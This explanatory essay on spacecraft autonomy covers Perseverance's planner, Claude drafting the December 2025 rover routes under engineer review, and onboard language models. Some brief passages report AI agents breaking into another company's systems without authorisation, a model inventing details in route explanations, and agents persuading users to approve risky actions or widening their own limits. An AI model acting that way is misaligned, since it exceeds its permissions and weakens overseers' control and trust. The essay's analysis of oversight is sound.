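Verification can use up the gain from autonomy. Cancro (2010), in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes how this became a problem at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which builds spacecraft for NASA. APL's fault protection consisted of "if-then" rules, each easy to understand. A 1997 spacecraft had 64 of them and a 2002 spacecraft had 259. The number of pairs of rules that might interfere with each other is

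n(n − 1)/2

which rises from 2,016 to 33,411. The rules had increased fourfold and the possible pairs almost seventeenfold. For STEREO, launched in 2006, acceptance testing took about 14 staff hours per requirement. At the same rate, the 154 requirements for the first release of Perseverance's planner would have taken more than 2,100 hours, without counting development, training or repeated tests.

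Automated checking can reduce the work. APL tried a model checker, a program that searches a model of the software for any case that violates a requirement. It checked up to one requirement per second. But Cancro warns that searching a large model can be impractical and that a model may differ from the real spacecraft. For example, a model of DART that assumed a perfect GPS receiver could have passed every check.

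Delay is another drawback. The planner's team had hoped to begin using it 90 days after Perseverance landed in February 2021, but regular use began more than two and a half years after landing. During the wait, engineers gained real plans to test with, but the mission went without the planner's savings.

The team responded by releasing the planner in stages. Operators began saving energy with the first release while engineers were still testing the second. The team could also drop features that weren't worth keeping. For example, the planner's software includes the expanding activities and switch groups described earlier, but Waldram lists them among the features that Perseverance will not use.

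Staged release has drawbacks too. With the first release, the rover couldn't use saved energy for extra work on the same sol, and Parjan and Gaines estimate that about 20 percent of the savings was wasted because the battery had reached its charge limit. Strict early rules reduced the risk but delayed some of the benefit that would justify the effort. That is reasonable for a mission that lasts years, but a 30-day lander mission might end before the second release.

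### Which methods need a closed list of actions

Perseverance's planner works only with the activities in its plan file and the heating, waking and sleeping that support them. Several of the methods that made it trustworthy depend on this restriction. The termination proof requires a limit on the number of activities, and the function tests require a known set of rules and dependencies. To simulate a day in advance, engineers need to estimate how long each activity takes and how much energy it uses, which they couldn't do for activities that the software would create later.

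Fault monitors depend less on the list of actions, since a limit on battery charge applies to any activity. But engineers have to list the dangers, and the spacecraft needs a sensor that can detect each one. For example, Perseverance's hazard detection doesn't recognise sand, even if the list of permitted driving commands is short. A pre-authorised abort also works for actions that nobody listed, as long as a safe retreat is still possible when it begins.

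A half-hour trial with dummy activities was informative because the same scheduling rules would later handle the real ones. Staged release could also be used with an open list, but the early stages would provide weaker evidence, because software that can devise new kinds of action may behave differently when it has more time, equipment and choices.

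## A general-purpose model plans a rover's route from Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), Perseverance drove two routes whose waypoints came from Claude, a general-purpose AI model. Claude is a vision-language model, meaning it takes both images and text as input, and people also use it to write emails and software. JPL's Rover Operations Center led the demonstration with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Human planners had placed the waypoints for NASA's Mars rovers for the previous 28 years.

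Engineers designed AutoNav, AEGIS and Perseverance's onboard planner each for one kind of task. Claude is a general-purpose model, so JPL had to give it knowledge of rover driving along with the data.

### From orbital images to rover commands

The main accounts are JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Together they give these steps:

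1. JPL engineers gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover. They supplied this material through Claude Code, a tool in which the model can read files and write programs.
2. Claude analysed overhead images from the HiRISE camera and slope data from digital elevation models, which are maps of ground height. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features.
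3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints.
4. It reviewed its own draft and revised the waypoints.
5. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a text format that engineers first developed for Spirit and Opportunity.
6. JPL engineers ran the commands through a simulation, reviewed the route and made some changes.
7. They sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

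Human planners usually place waypoints up to 100 metres apart. If each of Claude's segments ended in a waypoint, the second drive had about 25, while a human plan might have had three or four. Closely spaced waypoints keep the rover nearer the planned path and leave less of the route for AutoNav to determine.

In the step 4 review, Claude could catch a waypoint on a visible boulder or a segment that crossed a steep slope. But it checked the draft against the same images and slope data, so it couldn't find a hazard that they didn't show.

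The second drive took two and a half hours at an average of about 98 metres per hour, close to Perseverance's usual speed when it avoids hazards by itself.

### What the engineers checked and changed

Anthropic reports that the plans needed only minor changes. The rover drivers made one of them where the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the rover's cameras, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there.

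This change may have mattered more than "minor" suggests. AutoNav doesn't detect sand, so the rover was unlikely to correct a mistake about the ripples by itself.

It also shows that Claude had less information than the people who checked its work. JPL's release says Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but human planners also use ground-level images. *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, NASA's caption to a map of the second drive, adds that the rover drivers planned the first stretch themselves, using the rover's images of the ground ahead. It is fairer to say that Claude drafted most of the route from the orbital part of the planners' data.

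The simulation used JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. Engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are readings a spacecraft reports about itself. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, and that the team uses it every day.

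The large number of variables let the engineers examine the rover's behaviour in detail, but it doesn't indicate how accurately the simulation represented the ground. If the terrain data described loose sand as firm soil, every simulated reading could look normal. The simulation therefore tested the commands well but was less able to test the choice of route.

### Who decided what

In their review of AI in space science, Wang and colleagues recommend distinguishing where the data come from, where the computing happens and where the action happens. For these drives, the data came from Mars orbit, Claude ran on Earth, and the rover drove on the Martian surface.

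| Decision | Who or what made it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| First stretch of the second drive | Human rover drivers | Earth |
| Draft of the waypoints | Claude | Earth |
| Changes to the draft and approval | JPL engineers | Earth |
| Path between the waypoints | The rover's own software | Mars |

The rover's software could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones", which NASA's map marks in pale green. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates these choices for the second drive, using black lines to show the paths the rover is evaluating.

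Claude took no part in this stage. It couldn't see the images the rover took during the drive or change the route. The rover would have handled the commands the same way if a person had written them. Because Claude worked on Earth, engineers could reject a waypoint before the rover moved.

Several press accounts overstated Claude's role. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) describes a route "planned and executed entirely" by a vision-language model. However, Perseverance's own software executed the route, and the description omits the engineers' changes to the plan. Space.com's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* calls the drive "fully planned" by AI and says the planning involved no manual input.

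JPL probably encouraged this reading by writing, in the introduction to its release, that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That claim is hard to reconcile with NASA's map caption and Anthropic's account of the changes.

The Universe Today headline *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* is true only if "AI" includes AutoNav, which had already been driving the rover for years.

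### How much two drives can prove

The demonstration showed that a general-purpose model can turn orbital data into a route that experienced rover drivers will accept after small corrections, and that a rover on Mars can then drive it. But two successful drives provide little evidence about reliability. Even if such plans failed 78 percent of the time, two in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. The actual failure rate is surely much lower, but estimating it would take more drives.

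The drives also tested the whole process, including the engineers' corrections and AutoNav's steering. NASA's map shows Claude's route and the rover's actual track as separate lines. A gap between them could come from a human correction or from AutoNav avoiding a rock, so we can't judge Claude's work from the map alone.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude in this way would halve route-planning time and make the drives more consistent. No published timings support this forecast. The time saved overall would also depend on how much of the work is route planning. If the team needed six hours to prepare a sol's plan, two of them for the route, halving the route work would save one hour, or a sixth of the total. If other staff were working in parallel and still needed six hours, the plan would be ready no sooner, although the rover drivers would have an extra hour for other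 work.

Having a model draft the route saves time only if reviewing the draft takes less time than writing the route, but a hurried review catches fewer mistakes. In a hypothetical case where 4 percent of human drafts contain a dangerous error and reviewers miss one such error in ten, 0.4 percent of drives go ahead with a dangerous error. If a model's drafts contain half as many errors, but reviewers come to trust them and miss one in four, the share rises to 0.5 percent.

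A direct comparison with human planners would settle much of this. Planners and the model could each write routes for the same terrain from the same images, and rover drivers could then judge the routes without knowing which were the model's. The test should count all staff time, including time spent preparing the model's material and making corrections. It should also include difficult ground, such as the loose soil of Summerland Trail.

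Neither JPL nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison, or a technical paper on the drives. Both have an interest in presenting the demonstration as a success. Researchers who mention the demonstration have had to rely on the announcements. For example, *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, November 2026) cites JPL's press release.

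There is no public record so far of Claude or a similar model planning further drives in 2026. In October, Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, said the team was still exploring generative tools for guiding AutoNav. That month, Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* still described AutoNav as finding its way between waypoints that NASA specialists chose.

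### When a model explains a route

Reviewers may also want a model to explain a route, and an explanation is harder to test than a waypoint. Ho and colleagues studied route explanations with a simulated lunar rover based on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. Conventional software planned the route. A language model answered scientists' questions about it and could rerun the planner under new conditions, but couldn't override the planner's decisions.

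The team prepared 115 questions and measured how well the answers matched the planner's output and mission documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 27 percent when it received only the question and 91 percent when it also had access to the planner and the documents. The remaining errors could be hard to spot. Asked how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, the model produced either the correct formula or a false account in which uncertainty only broke ties, depending on the wording of the question.

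Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65 percent with the same access, but this figure is unreliable because GPT-5.4, which scored the answers, agreed with human labels only half the time. When Opus scored GPT-5.4's answers, the agreement was 88 percent. The team also read the answers and found that Opus often added invented details to correct facts. For example, when asked how much time the plan left under its 24-hour limit, Opus said that one segment contributed 1.4 hours of the margin, but that number came from none of its tools.

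These tests used a different task from the Mars drives, and neither JPL nor Anthropic names the version of Claude that planned the drives. The tests are still a good reason to check a model's route against the terrain data rather than accept its written reasons as evidence.

### Language models in orbit

A few language models have run in space, on tasks much smaller than planning a rover's drive. In August 2024, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced one on the International Space Station that was believed to be the first (Consulting Magazine, *Booz Allen Deploys Generative AI in Space*, 2024).

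Its successor, Space Llama, runs a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the station's Spaceborne Computer-2. It is meant to help people find information in technical documents without an internet connection, according to Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025). Booz Allen says its main uses are repairs and responding to faults. The companies said a test on 24 April 2025 found the system "fully functional", Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*. That shows the software ran, but not how often its answers were right. Space Llama supplies information to astronauts and has no role in controlling the station.

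*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a September 2025 experiment that gave a model called Qwen2.5 a small amount of control. The experiment ran on a computer mounted outside the station's Columbus module. A controller that used reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from rewards for good results, kept the computer below 57 °C. It did this by changing the speed of 15 processor cores and switching them on or off while an artificial workload kept them busy. Qwen2.5 adjusted one number, which set how much the controller experimented with new actions. The controller applied each new value immediately, without human approval.

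The model took between 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to answer in ground tests, because it ran on a single core. In orbit, the station passes from sunlight to shade about every 45 minutes, so an answer could be out of date by the time it arrived. Mousist tried two intervals between adjustments:

| Setup | Times over the limit in 24 hours | Average processor use |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 66 | 40% |
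| With the model, every 15 minutes | 82 | 23% |
| With the model, every 90 minutes | 22 | 48% |

The 90-minute interval matches one orbit, and conditions in one orbit are usually similar to those in the next. The improvement is large, but the results varied a good deal between runs, and the difference between 66 and 82 is well within that variation. It's also unclear how much the language model contributed. Its instructions already specified which range of values suited which results, so a few lines of ordinary code might have done as well. Mousist compared the model only with the controller's built-in adjustment method.

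*Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other cases but gives no task results for either. In July 2025, China's space station received an assistant that combines onboard and ground models, and a satellite with an NVIDIA H100 processor has run the Gemma model.

Memory is one reason why larger models stay on the ground. A model with n parameters, its learned numerical settings, needs roughly

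n × b/8 bytes

if each parameter takes up b bits. Qwen2.5 in the station experiment had 1.54 billion parameters of 4 bits each, or about 770 megabytes. That is three times the 256 megabytes of working memory in Perseverance's main computer. A 235-billion-parameter vision-language model that researchers have tested for servicing satellites, in simulation and on a robot on Earth, would need about 118 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

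Storing parameters with fewer bits saves memory but can change the model's output, so tests of the original don't fully apply to the compressed version. Deng and colleagues measure the change with K, the average divergence between the two versions' probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. The average gap between the two sets of probabilities is then at most

√(K/2)

If K is 0.02, the two versions could be made to agree on at least 90 percent of next tokens, on average, but only for the text used in the test. When a model writes its own text, one different word can change everything that follows. Deng and colleagues ran their tests on ordinary computers with general questions, so the tests don't measure how a compressed model would perform on a space task.

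The ECSS handbook on machine learning doesn't yet cover large language models. Deng and colleagues propose that an onboard model's output go through the same checks as any other planner's, and that conventional controllers keep authority over movement.

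## Where tools end and general-purpose agents begin

AI companies sell many of their newer systems as "agents", but the word has no agreed meaning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A spacecraft's fault protection is an agent by that definition, because it reads a thermometer and switches off a heater.

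Company definitions are narrower but differ from each other. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires a language model that directs its own work and use of tools. Perseverance's onboard planner is an agent by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, since it contains no language model. It also fits the definition in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which covers software that can make plans to suit its circumstances in an unpredictable environment.

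The newer systems differ from the planner in being "general-purpose". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents as systems that pursue increasingly complex goals across several domains with little outside control. A 2023 definition they cite adds that nobody has specified the system's behaviour in advance. Under these definitions, a general-purpose agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and in many domains, taking actions that nobody listed beforehand.

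### Six possible dividing lines

General-purpose agents differ from tools in how much their goals leave open. Who sets the goal distinguishes them less well, because people usually set it for both. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, an agent at level 1 pursues a single goal fairly directly, and one at level 3 breaks a complex goal into subgoals. At level 5, it can also create its own goals and interpret vague ones. "Photograph this rock between 10:00 and 10:45" needs almost no interpretation, while "Look for signs of life" requires the agent to decide what counts as a sign, what would count against it and when to stop looking.

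Replacing the vague goal with a score wouldn't solve this. Xu and colleagues point out that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower the score, so a low score doesn't show whether the choice or the execution needs fixing. Vague goals also make an agent harder to command. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. Operators who must wait hours for the first result would have more reason to hesitate.

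A closed list of actions is a better dividing line. A list is closed in a useful sense only if engineers can state beforehand what each kind of action does, what it requires and what harm it could cause. The list doesn't have to be short. ENav considers about 1,700 paths in each cycle, and the possible routes over a long drive are practically countless, but engineers understand each short move. A keyboard of about 100 keys is an open list by this standard, because a person can use it to do almost anything on a computer. Twenty keystrokes allow 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, combinations, some of which delete files or send them to strangers.

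Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by which parts of a program people still control. In a "router", people decide how functions work, and the system decides when they run. In a "tool call", people choose which functions run, and the system decides how. In a "multi-step agent", people decide only which functions exist. A "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code. The scale is for systems that use machine-learned models, but it also suits spacecraft software. Perseverance's planner is closest to a router, even though it runs the rover's whole day. AEGIS is like a tool call because it chooses the target for a measurement that people have already scheduled. In December 2025, Claude wrote new commands, but engineers decided whether to run them.

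In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack over several days. The agents' open list of actions permitted this, but Perseverance's planner couldn't do anything comparable because its list is closed.

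Breadth of competence easily separates Claude from AEGIS, but even general-purpose systems have uneven breadth. Lassiter and Bent cite research finding that agents trained on spatial tasks at one scale, whether centimetres, metres or kilometres, fail at another. Claude placed waypoints ten metres apart on orbital images, but that doesn't show it could position a drill on a pebble. Breadth also makes failures harder to predict, because AEGIS fails by picking a poor target, while a broad system can fail in any field it covers.

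How long a system runs unsupervised is a poor way to separate tools from general-purpose agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

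During a drive on Mars, the signal delay leaves people with even less control than an observer. By this measure, ENav is more autonomous than most office software. That doesn't make it more of an agent, because Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In their example, a program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

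Time does matter for the build-up of errors. If each step has a chance ε of an error that nothing corrects, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent after ten steps and 63 percent after a hundred. This calculation applies to both tools and agents, but engineers know what kinds of errors a tool can make.

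None of the tools on Perseverance can change its own limits. Engineers had to raise ENav's tilt limit themselves. Some software can adjust a setting within a fixed range, but that is different from being able to widen the range. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code beyond the constraints people have set, and they argue that nobody should build such systems. Of the six lines, this one marks danger most clearly, but it doesn't define a general-purpose agent, because such an agent could have broad skills and an open-ended set of actions while separate hardware enforced its limits.

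An agent might also widen its limits indirectly. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose aims differ from its users' could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. On a distant lander, the agent's own reports could be the main evidence people have when deciding whether to give it more autonomy.

Exhaustive testing can't separate tools from general-purpose agents, because almost no software can be tested exhaustively. Engineers can't test a satellite's cloud filter on every image it might receive, but they know the worst it can do because it can only keep or discard an image. Nobody can list every output of a system that writes its own programs, so tests can only sample its behaviour.

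### Six systems side by side

The table applies the four questions about delegated decisions, together with these criteria, to five real systems and an imaginary one. The imaginary system is a general-purpose model on board a lander, told to look for signs of life and allowed to write and run its own programs.

| | Fault protection | AEGIS | ENav | Onboard planner | Claude, December 2025 | Imagined life-search agent |
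|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it choose? | When a stored response runs | A target for the laser | A path | When activities run, and whether they run | Waypoints for a draft route | What to measure, where and how |
| From which options? | Stored responses (closed list) | Objects outlined in an image (closed) | Short paths near the rover (closed) | Start times in each activity's window (closed) | Any point on the orbital images, but only driving commands for the rover | Anything its programs can make the lander do (open) |
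| Who sets the goal and the criterion? | Engineers | Scientists | Rover drivers set the goal, engineers the criterion | Operators set goals and priorities, engineers the scheduling rules | JPL set the goal, and Claude interpreted it | People set the goal, and the agent interprets it |
| What can stop or undo the choice? | Operators can switch the function off, after a delay | Safety checks before firing; a laser shot is permanent | Safety check and keep-out zones; getting stuck may be permanent | Fault monitors; a later plan can repeat lost work | Engineers, before transmission | Onboard limits at once, people hours later; a used sample is gone |
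| How broad is its competence? | One job per rule | Target selection | Path-finding | Scheduling | Many fields | Many fields |
| How long does it work unsupervised? | The whole mission | Minutes | Hours | A sol or more | Only while drafting | Hours or days |
| Can it change its own limits? | No | No | No | No | No | Only if designers allow it or fail to prevent it |
| What can people test? | Every rule, but not every combination | Its choices on sample images | Its choices on sample terrain | Every rule, but not every schedule | Each route before use | Samples of its behaviour |

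In its column, Claude resembles the life-search agent in breadth and in interpreting a goal, but like the tools, it had no way to extend what the rover could do.

### Authority and breadth

Authority is the power to make decisions that take effect without further approval. The planner has authority over Perseverance's schedule, but its abilities are narrow and it can't analyse a photograph. In December 2025, Claude had broader abilities and could read images and write commands, but it had no authority to send the commands.

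Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of four systems show the same separation. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, Waymo is a self-driving car, and the other two are language models. Each scale goes from 0 to 5. "Efficacy" combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
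| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo has the most autonomy of the four but is less general than either language model. Four hand-picked systems can't establish a trend, but they show that high autonomy doesn't require high generality. Feng and colleagues make the same point by describing how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at all five levels of autonomy. The developer's choice of level determines how much the agent does without its user.

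Wang and colleagues add that a system's authority to make scientific decisions, its range of physical actions and its dependence on outside help vary separately. A more versatile arm can let a lander do new experiments without more authority, and better software can improve an old instrument without new hardware.

Authority and breadth are separate, and authority is much easier to add. Operators could give a model like Claude the authority to command a rover just by changing procedure so that its commands went to Mars without review. Giving the planner Claude's breadth would mean replacing it with a different kind of software.

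The change could also happen without anyone deciding to make it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's category of systems that affect the physical world only through people describes Claude's role in the drives. If those people approve everything, the system effectively has the authority itself. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, and note that an agent needing only a simple approval to act may be about as risky as one needing none. In December 2025 the rover drivers changed part of Claude's route, which is evidence that their review was more than a formality.

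### The argument that bounded tools are enough

The case for keeping general-purpose agents off spacecraft has five premises:

1. Delay, gaps in contact and low data rates force a spacecraft to make some decisions alone.
2. Engineers can list the kinds of decision before launch, such as which data to keep or how to get around a rock.
3. Bounded tools make these decisions well enough.
4. An open-ended agent adds risks that testing can't remove.
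5. A mission should accept extra risk only for a benefit that outweighs it.

If all five are true, a spacecraft has no need for a general-purpose agent and good reason not to carry one.

Nobody seriously disputes that spacecraft need to make some decisions onboard, but this applies only to decisions that can't wait for help from the ground. Wang and colleagues point out that a slow experiment in Earth orbit can remain under ground supervision.

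The claim that engineers can list the decisions in advance is the weakest of the five. It has been true of past missions partly because space agencies choose missions they know how to operate. A mission that needed an open-ended agent would probably never have got past the proposal stage, so past missions can't show how useful such an agent would have been. Wang (2025) argues in *Space AI* that delay and uncertainty make rigid, pre-programmed behaviour inadequate for many future missions. But the paper's examples of AI already meeting this need are rover navigation, collision avoidance by Starlink satellites and the landing of Falcon 9 boosters, which are all flexible but bounded tools.

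There is good evidence that tools perform well enough in the jobs they have been given so far. Xu and colleagues also observe that scripted laboratory platforms can produce rigorous evidence with little adaptive decision-making if they execute and validate each measurement carefully. Freedom to choose experiments therefore does not guarantee better science.

The premise about risk depends on what "remove" means. Let qᵢ be the chance that software misuses action i, and Lᵢ the loss if it does. With a closed list, the expected loss is roughly

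Σ qᵢLᵢ

When the list of actions an agent can take is open-ended, its risk includes an extra term, q₀L₀, which is the probability of an action nobody thought of times the loss it would cause. Engineers can't measure either number directly, but sample tests give some idea of q₀, and limits outside the agent, such as a minimum battery charge, can cap part of L₀. Engineers can therefore reduce the extra risk, though testing can't remove it.

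Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control people give up, partly because individually safe actions can do harm in combination. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the risk. But their analysis is mainly about harm to people, such as lost privacy, stolen money or physical injury. An agent on an icy moon would mostly endanger the mission, because nobody would be nearby to harm. Full autonomy could also be more beneficial there, because an agent on Earth can usually ask a person for help.

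The last premise can be put into numbers. Suppose an agent would multiply a mission's scientific return by g if all went well, but add a chance r of losing the mission before it returned anything. Carrying the agent is worthwhile only if

(1 − r)g > 1, which means r < 1 − 1/g

For a 10 percent gain, r has to be below about 9 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a team would need 32 full rehearsals in a row without a loss. A team could run that many, but the rehearsals would have to resemble the real mission, which is hard to arrange for a place where no spacecraft has landed.

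### Discoveries nobody listed

Bounded tools find what people programmed them to find. A general-purpose model might detect that an image is strange without a rule for that kind of strangeness, which would be an advantage over novelty detectors that compare rocks by a few chosen features. But the model would have learned what is normal largely from data about Earth, so it could flag ordinary Martian features and miss extraordinary ones.

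A model also doesn't need much authority to recognise something strange. It could mark the image, and the spacecraft could store it and send it early. The possibility of unforeseen discoveries on a mission that lasts for years is therefore a good reason for broader filters, with people still choosing the response. It's a reason for an agent only if the phenomenon won't last until people can respond.

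### A lander on Europa

The hardest case for bounded tools is a lander that may stop working before people can adapt to what it finds. The Europa lander concept described earlier would last about 30 days, and a radio signal takes up to an hour each way. Europa rotates once about every 85 hours, so from most of its surface Earth is above the horizon for roughly 42 hours and then below it for as long.

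Without a relay satellite, 30 days would include about eight periods of contact. If each round of data and commands took 12 hours, including the signal's travel time, each period would allow three rounds, or about 25 over the mission. People could still make many of the important decisions, but between contact periods the lander would have to work alone or wait, and waiting every time would use up half its life.

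Suppose the lander's saw hits a crust of salt where its designers expected ice, just after Earth has set. A bounded tool could try the cutting methods on its list and then stop, while an agent could invent a new one. Wang and colleagues argue that robots with wider physical abilities are most useful when the work goes beyond what the tested instruments can do and help can't arrive in time. They want designers to justify the extra ability by explaining which scientific question is blocked, which observation or action is missing, and why neither the existing equipment nor the available help can supply it.

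For the salt crust, improved hardware might be a better choice than an agent. An agent could only use the tools already on the lander, while a second type of cutter would help even a simple program. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any added ability with dedicated mechanisms, spare equipment and operation with human support.

An agent's mistakes are also more serious on a short mission. The lander could process only a limited number of samples, and an agent might use them all on a poorly chosen test. It might also mistake a completed action for a valid experiment. Wang and colleagues describe a pump that runs as commanded but delivers an unknown amount of liquid. An agent that overlooked this could report signs of life, or their absence, from an invalid measurement.

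If a general-purpose agent behaved strangely, engineers might not have time to find out why. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges that fully investigating an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. By contrast, engineers found the cause of the Remote Agent's error within hours.

The Europa case weakens the argument for bounded tools, because stopping to wait for instructions uses up the lander's limited working time. But an agent wouldn't have to run the whole mission. The lander could use bounded tools for the first weeks and give an agent more freedom near the end, when the main results had reached Earth and little working life remained. A failure would then lose much less, so even an agent with an uncertain failure rate could be worth trying.

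### A general-purpose model under review

The December 2025 drives are a counterexample to the claim that general-purpose models are unacceptable in themselves. Claude's breadth was useful, and it posed little direct danger to the rover because engineers could reject Claude's work. The objection to open-ended agents is therefore more about their authority and the lack of a fixed list of actions than about their breadth.

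Human review works only if people have enough time and information to find mistakes and the system waits for their answer. A route on a map meets these conditions well. An agent that works for 42 hours without contact does not, and even with contact it would have to identify when to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are important enough to need it.

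Another arrangement would put a general-purpose model on board but let it choose only from a closed list of actions, with conventional software checking each choice. The whole system would be a bounded tool because the model couldn't invent an action, though it could waste time by choosing badly. Research on Perseverance's navigation has tried a similar approach, in which a learned model ranks paths and the ACE safety check can still reject them. Using a general-purpose model this way would be worthwhile only if it chose better than a simpler program, and it would lose the ability to improvise that made an agent attractive on Europa.

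### Whether small steps erase the line

Perseverance's planner gained autonomy in stages, and future software could continue in the same way. It might let a model choose activities from a list, then adjust their settings, then write new activities, and finally change its own limits. Each step seems small, and if no single step turns a tool into a general-purpose agent, there can seem to be no real difference between the two.

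The same reasoning appears in the old puzzle about a heap of sand, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But the two ends of a gradual transition can still differ, and people can set a useful limit between them. ENav needs a tilt limit, for example, and engineers have good reasons to set it at roughly 24 degrees, even though a slope of 24.1 degrees is hardly different.

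The steps also differ in size. Adding one activity to a list of 20 adds a single option, while permission to write programs makes the list endless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a new tool, more memory or a new deployment can greatly change what an agent can do even if the underlying model doesn't change. An engineer might make such a change with one line in a settings file, so the size of a step should be judged by the actions it makes possible rather than the work it takes.

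The practical danger of small steps is harder to dismiss. Suppose each of ten upgrades adds a 0.5 percent chance of losing the mission. The total is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9 percent

A team that compares each version only with the previous one never sees an increase of more than about half a percent. Each approval may look reasonable, even though the team would have rejected the final version at the start.

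Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it. They would allow faster renewal for minor updates, which saves work but lets a long series of small changes go without close examination. Comparing each new version with the first certified version, as well as the most recent one, would reveal the accumulated change.

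It also helps if people can withdraw autonomy they have granted. ECSS requires that ground controllers be able to switch off each autonomous function individually, so a team that loses confidence in one can keep the others. This is simple when path-finding, targeting and scheduling are separate programs, but a general-purpose agent might use one model for all three. Operators could take away its access to the laser or the wheels, but if they distrusted its judgement about rocks, they could not switch off that function alone.
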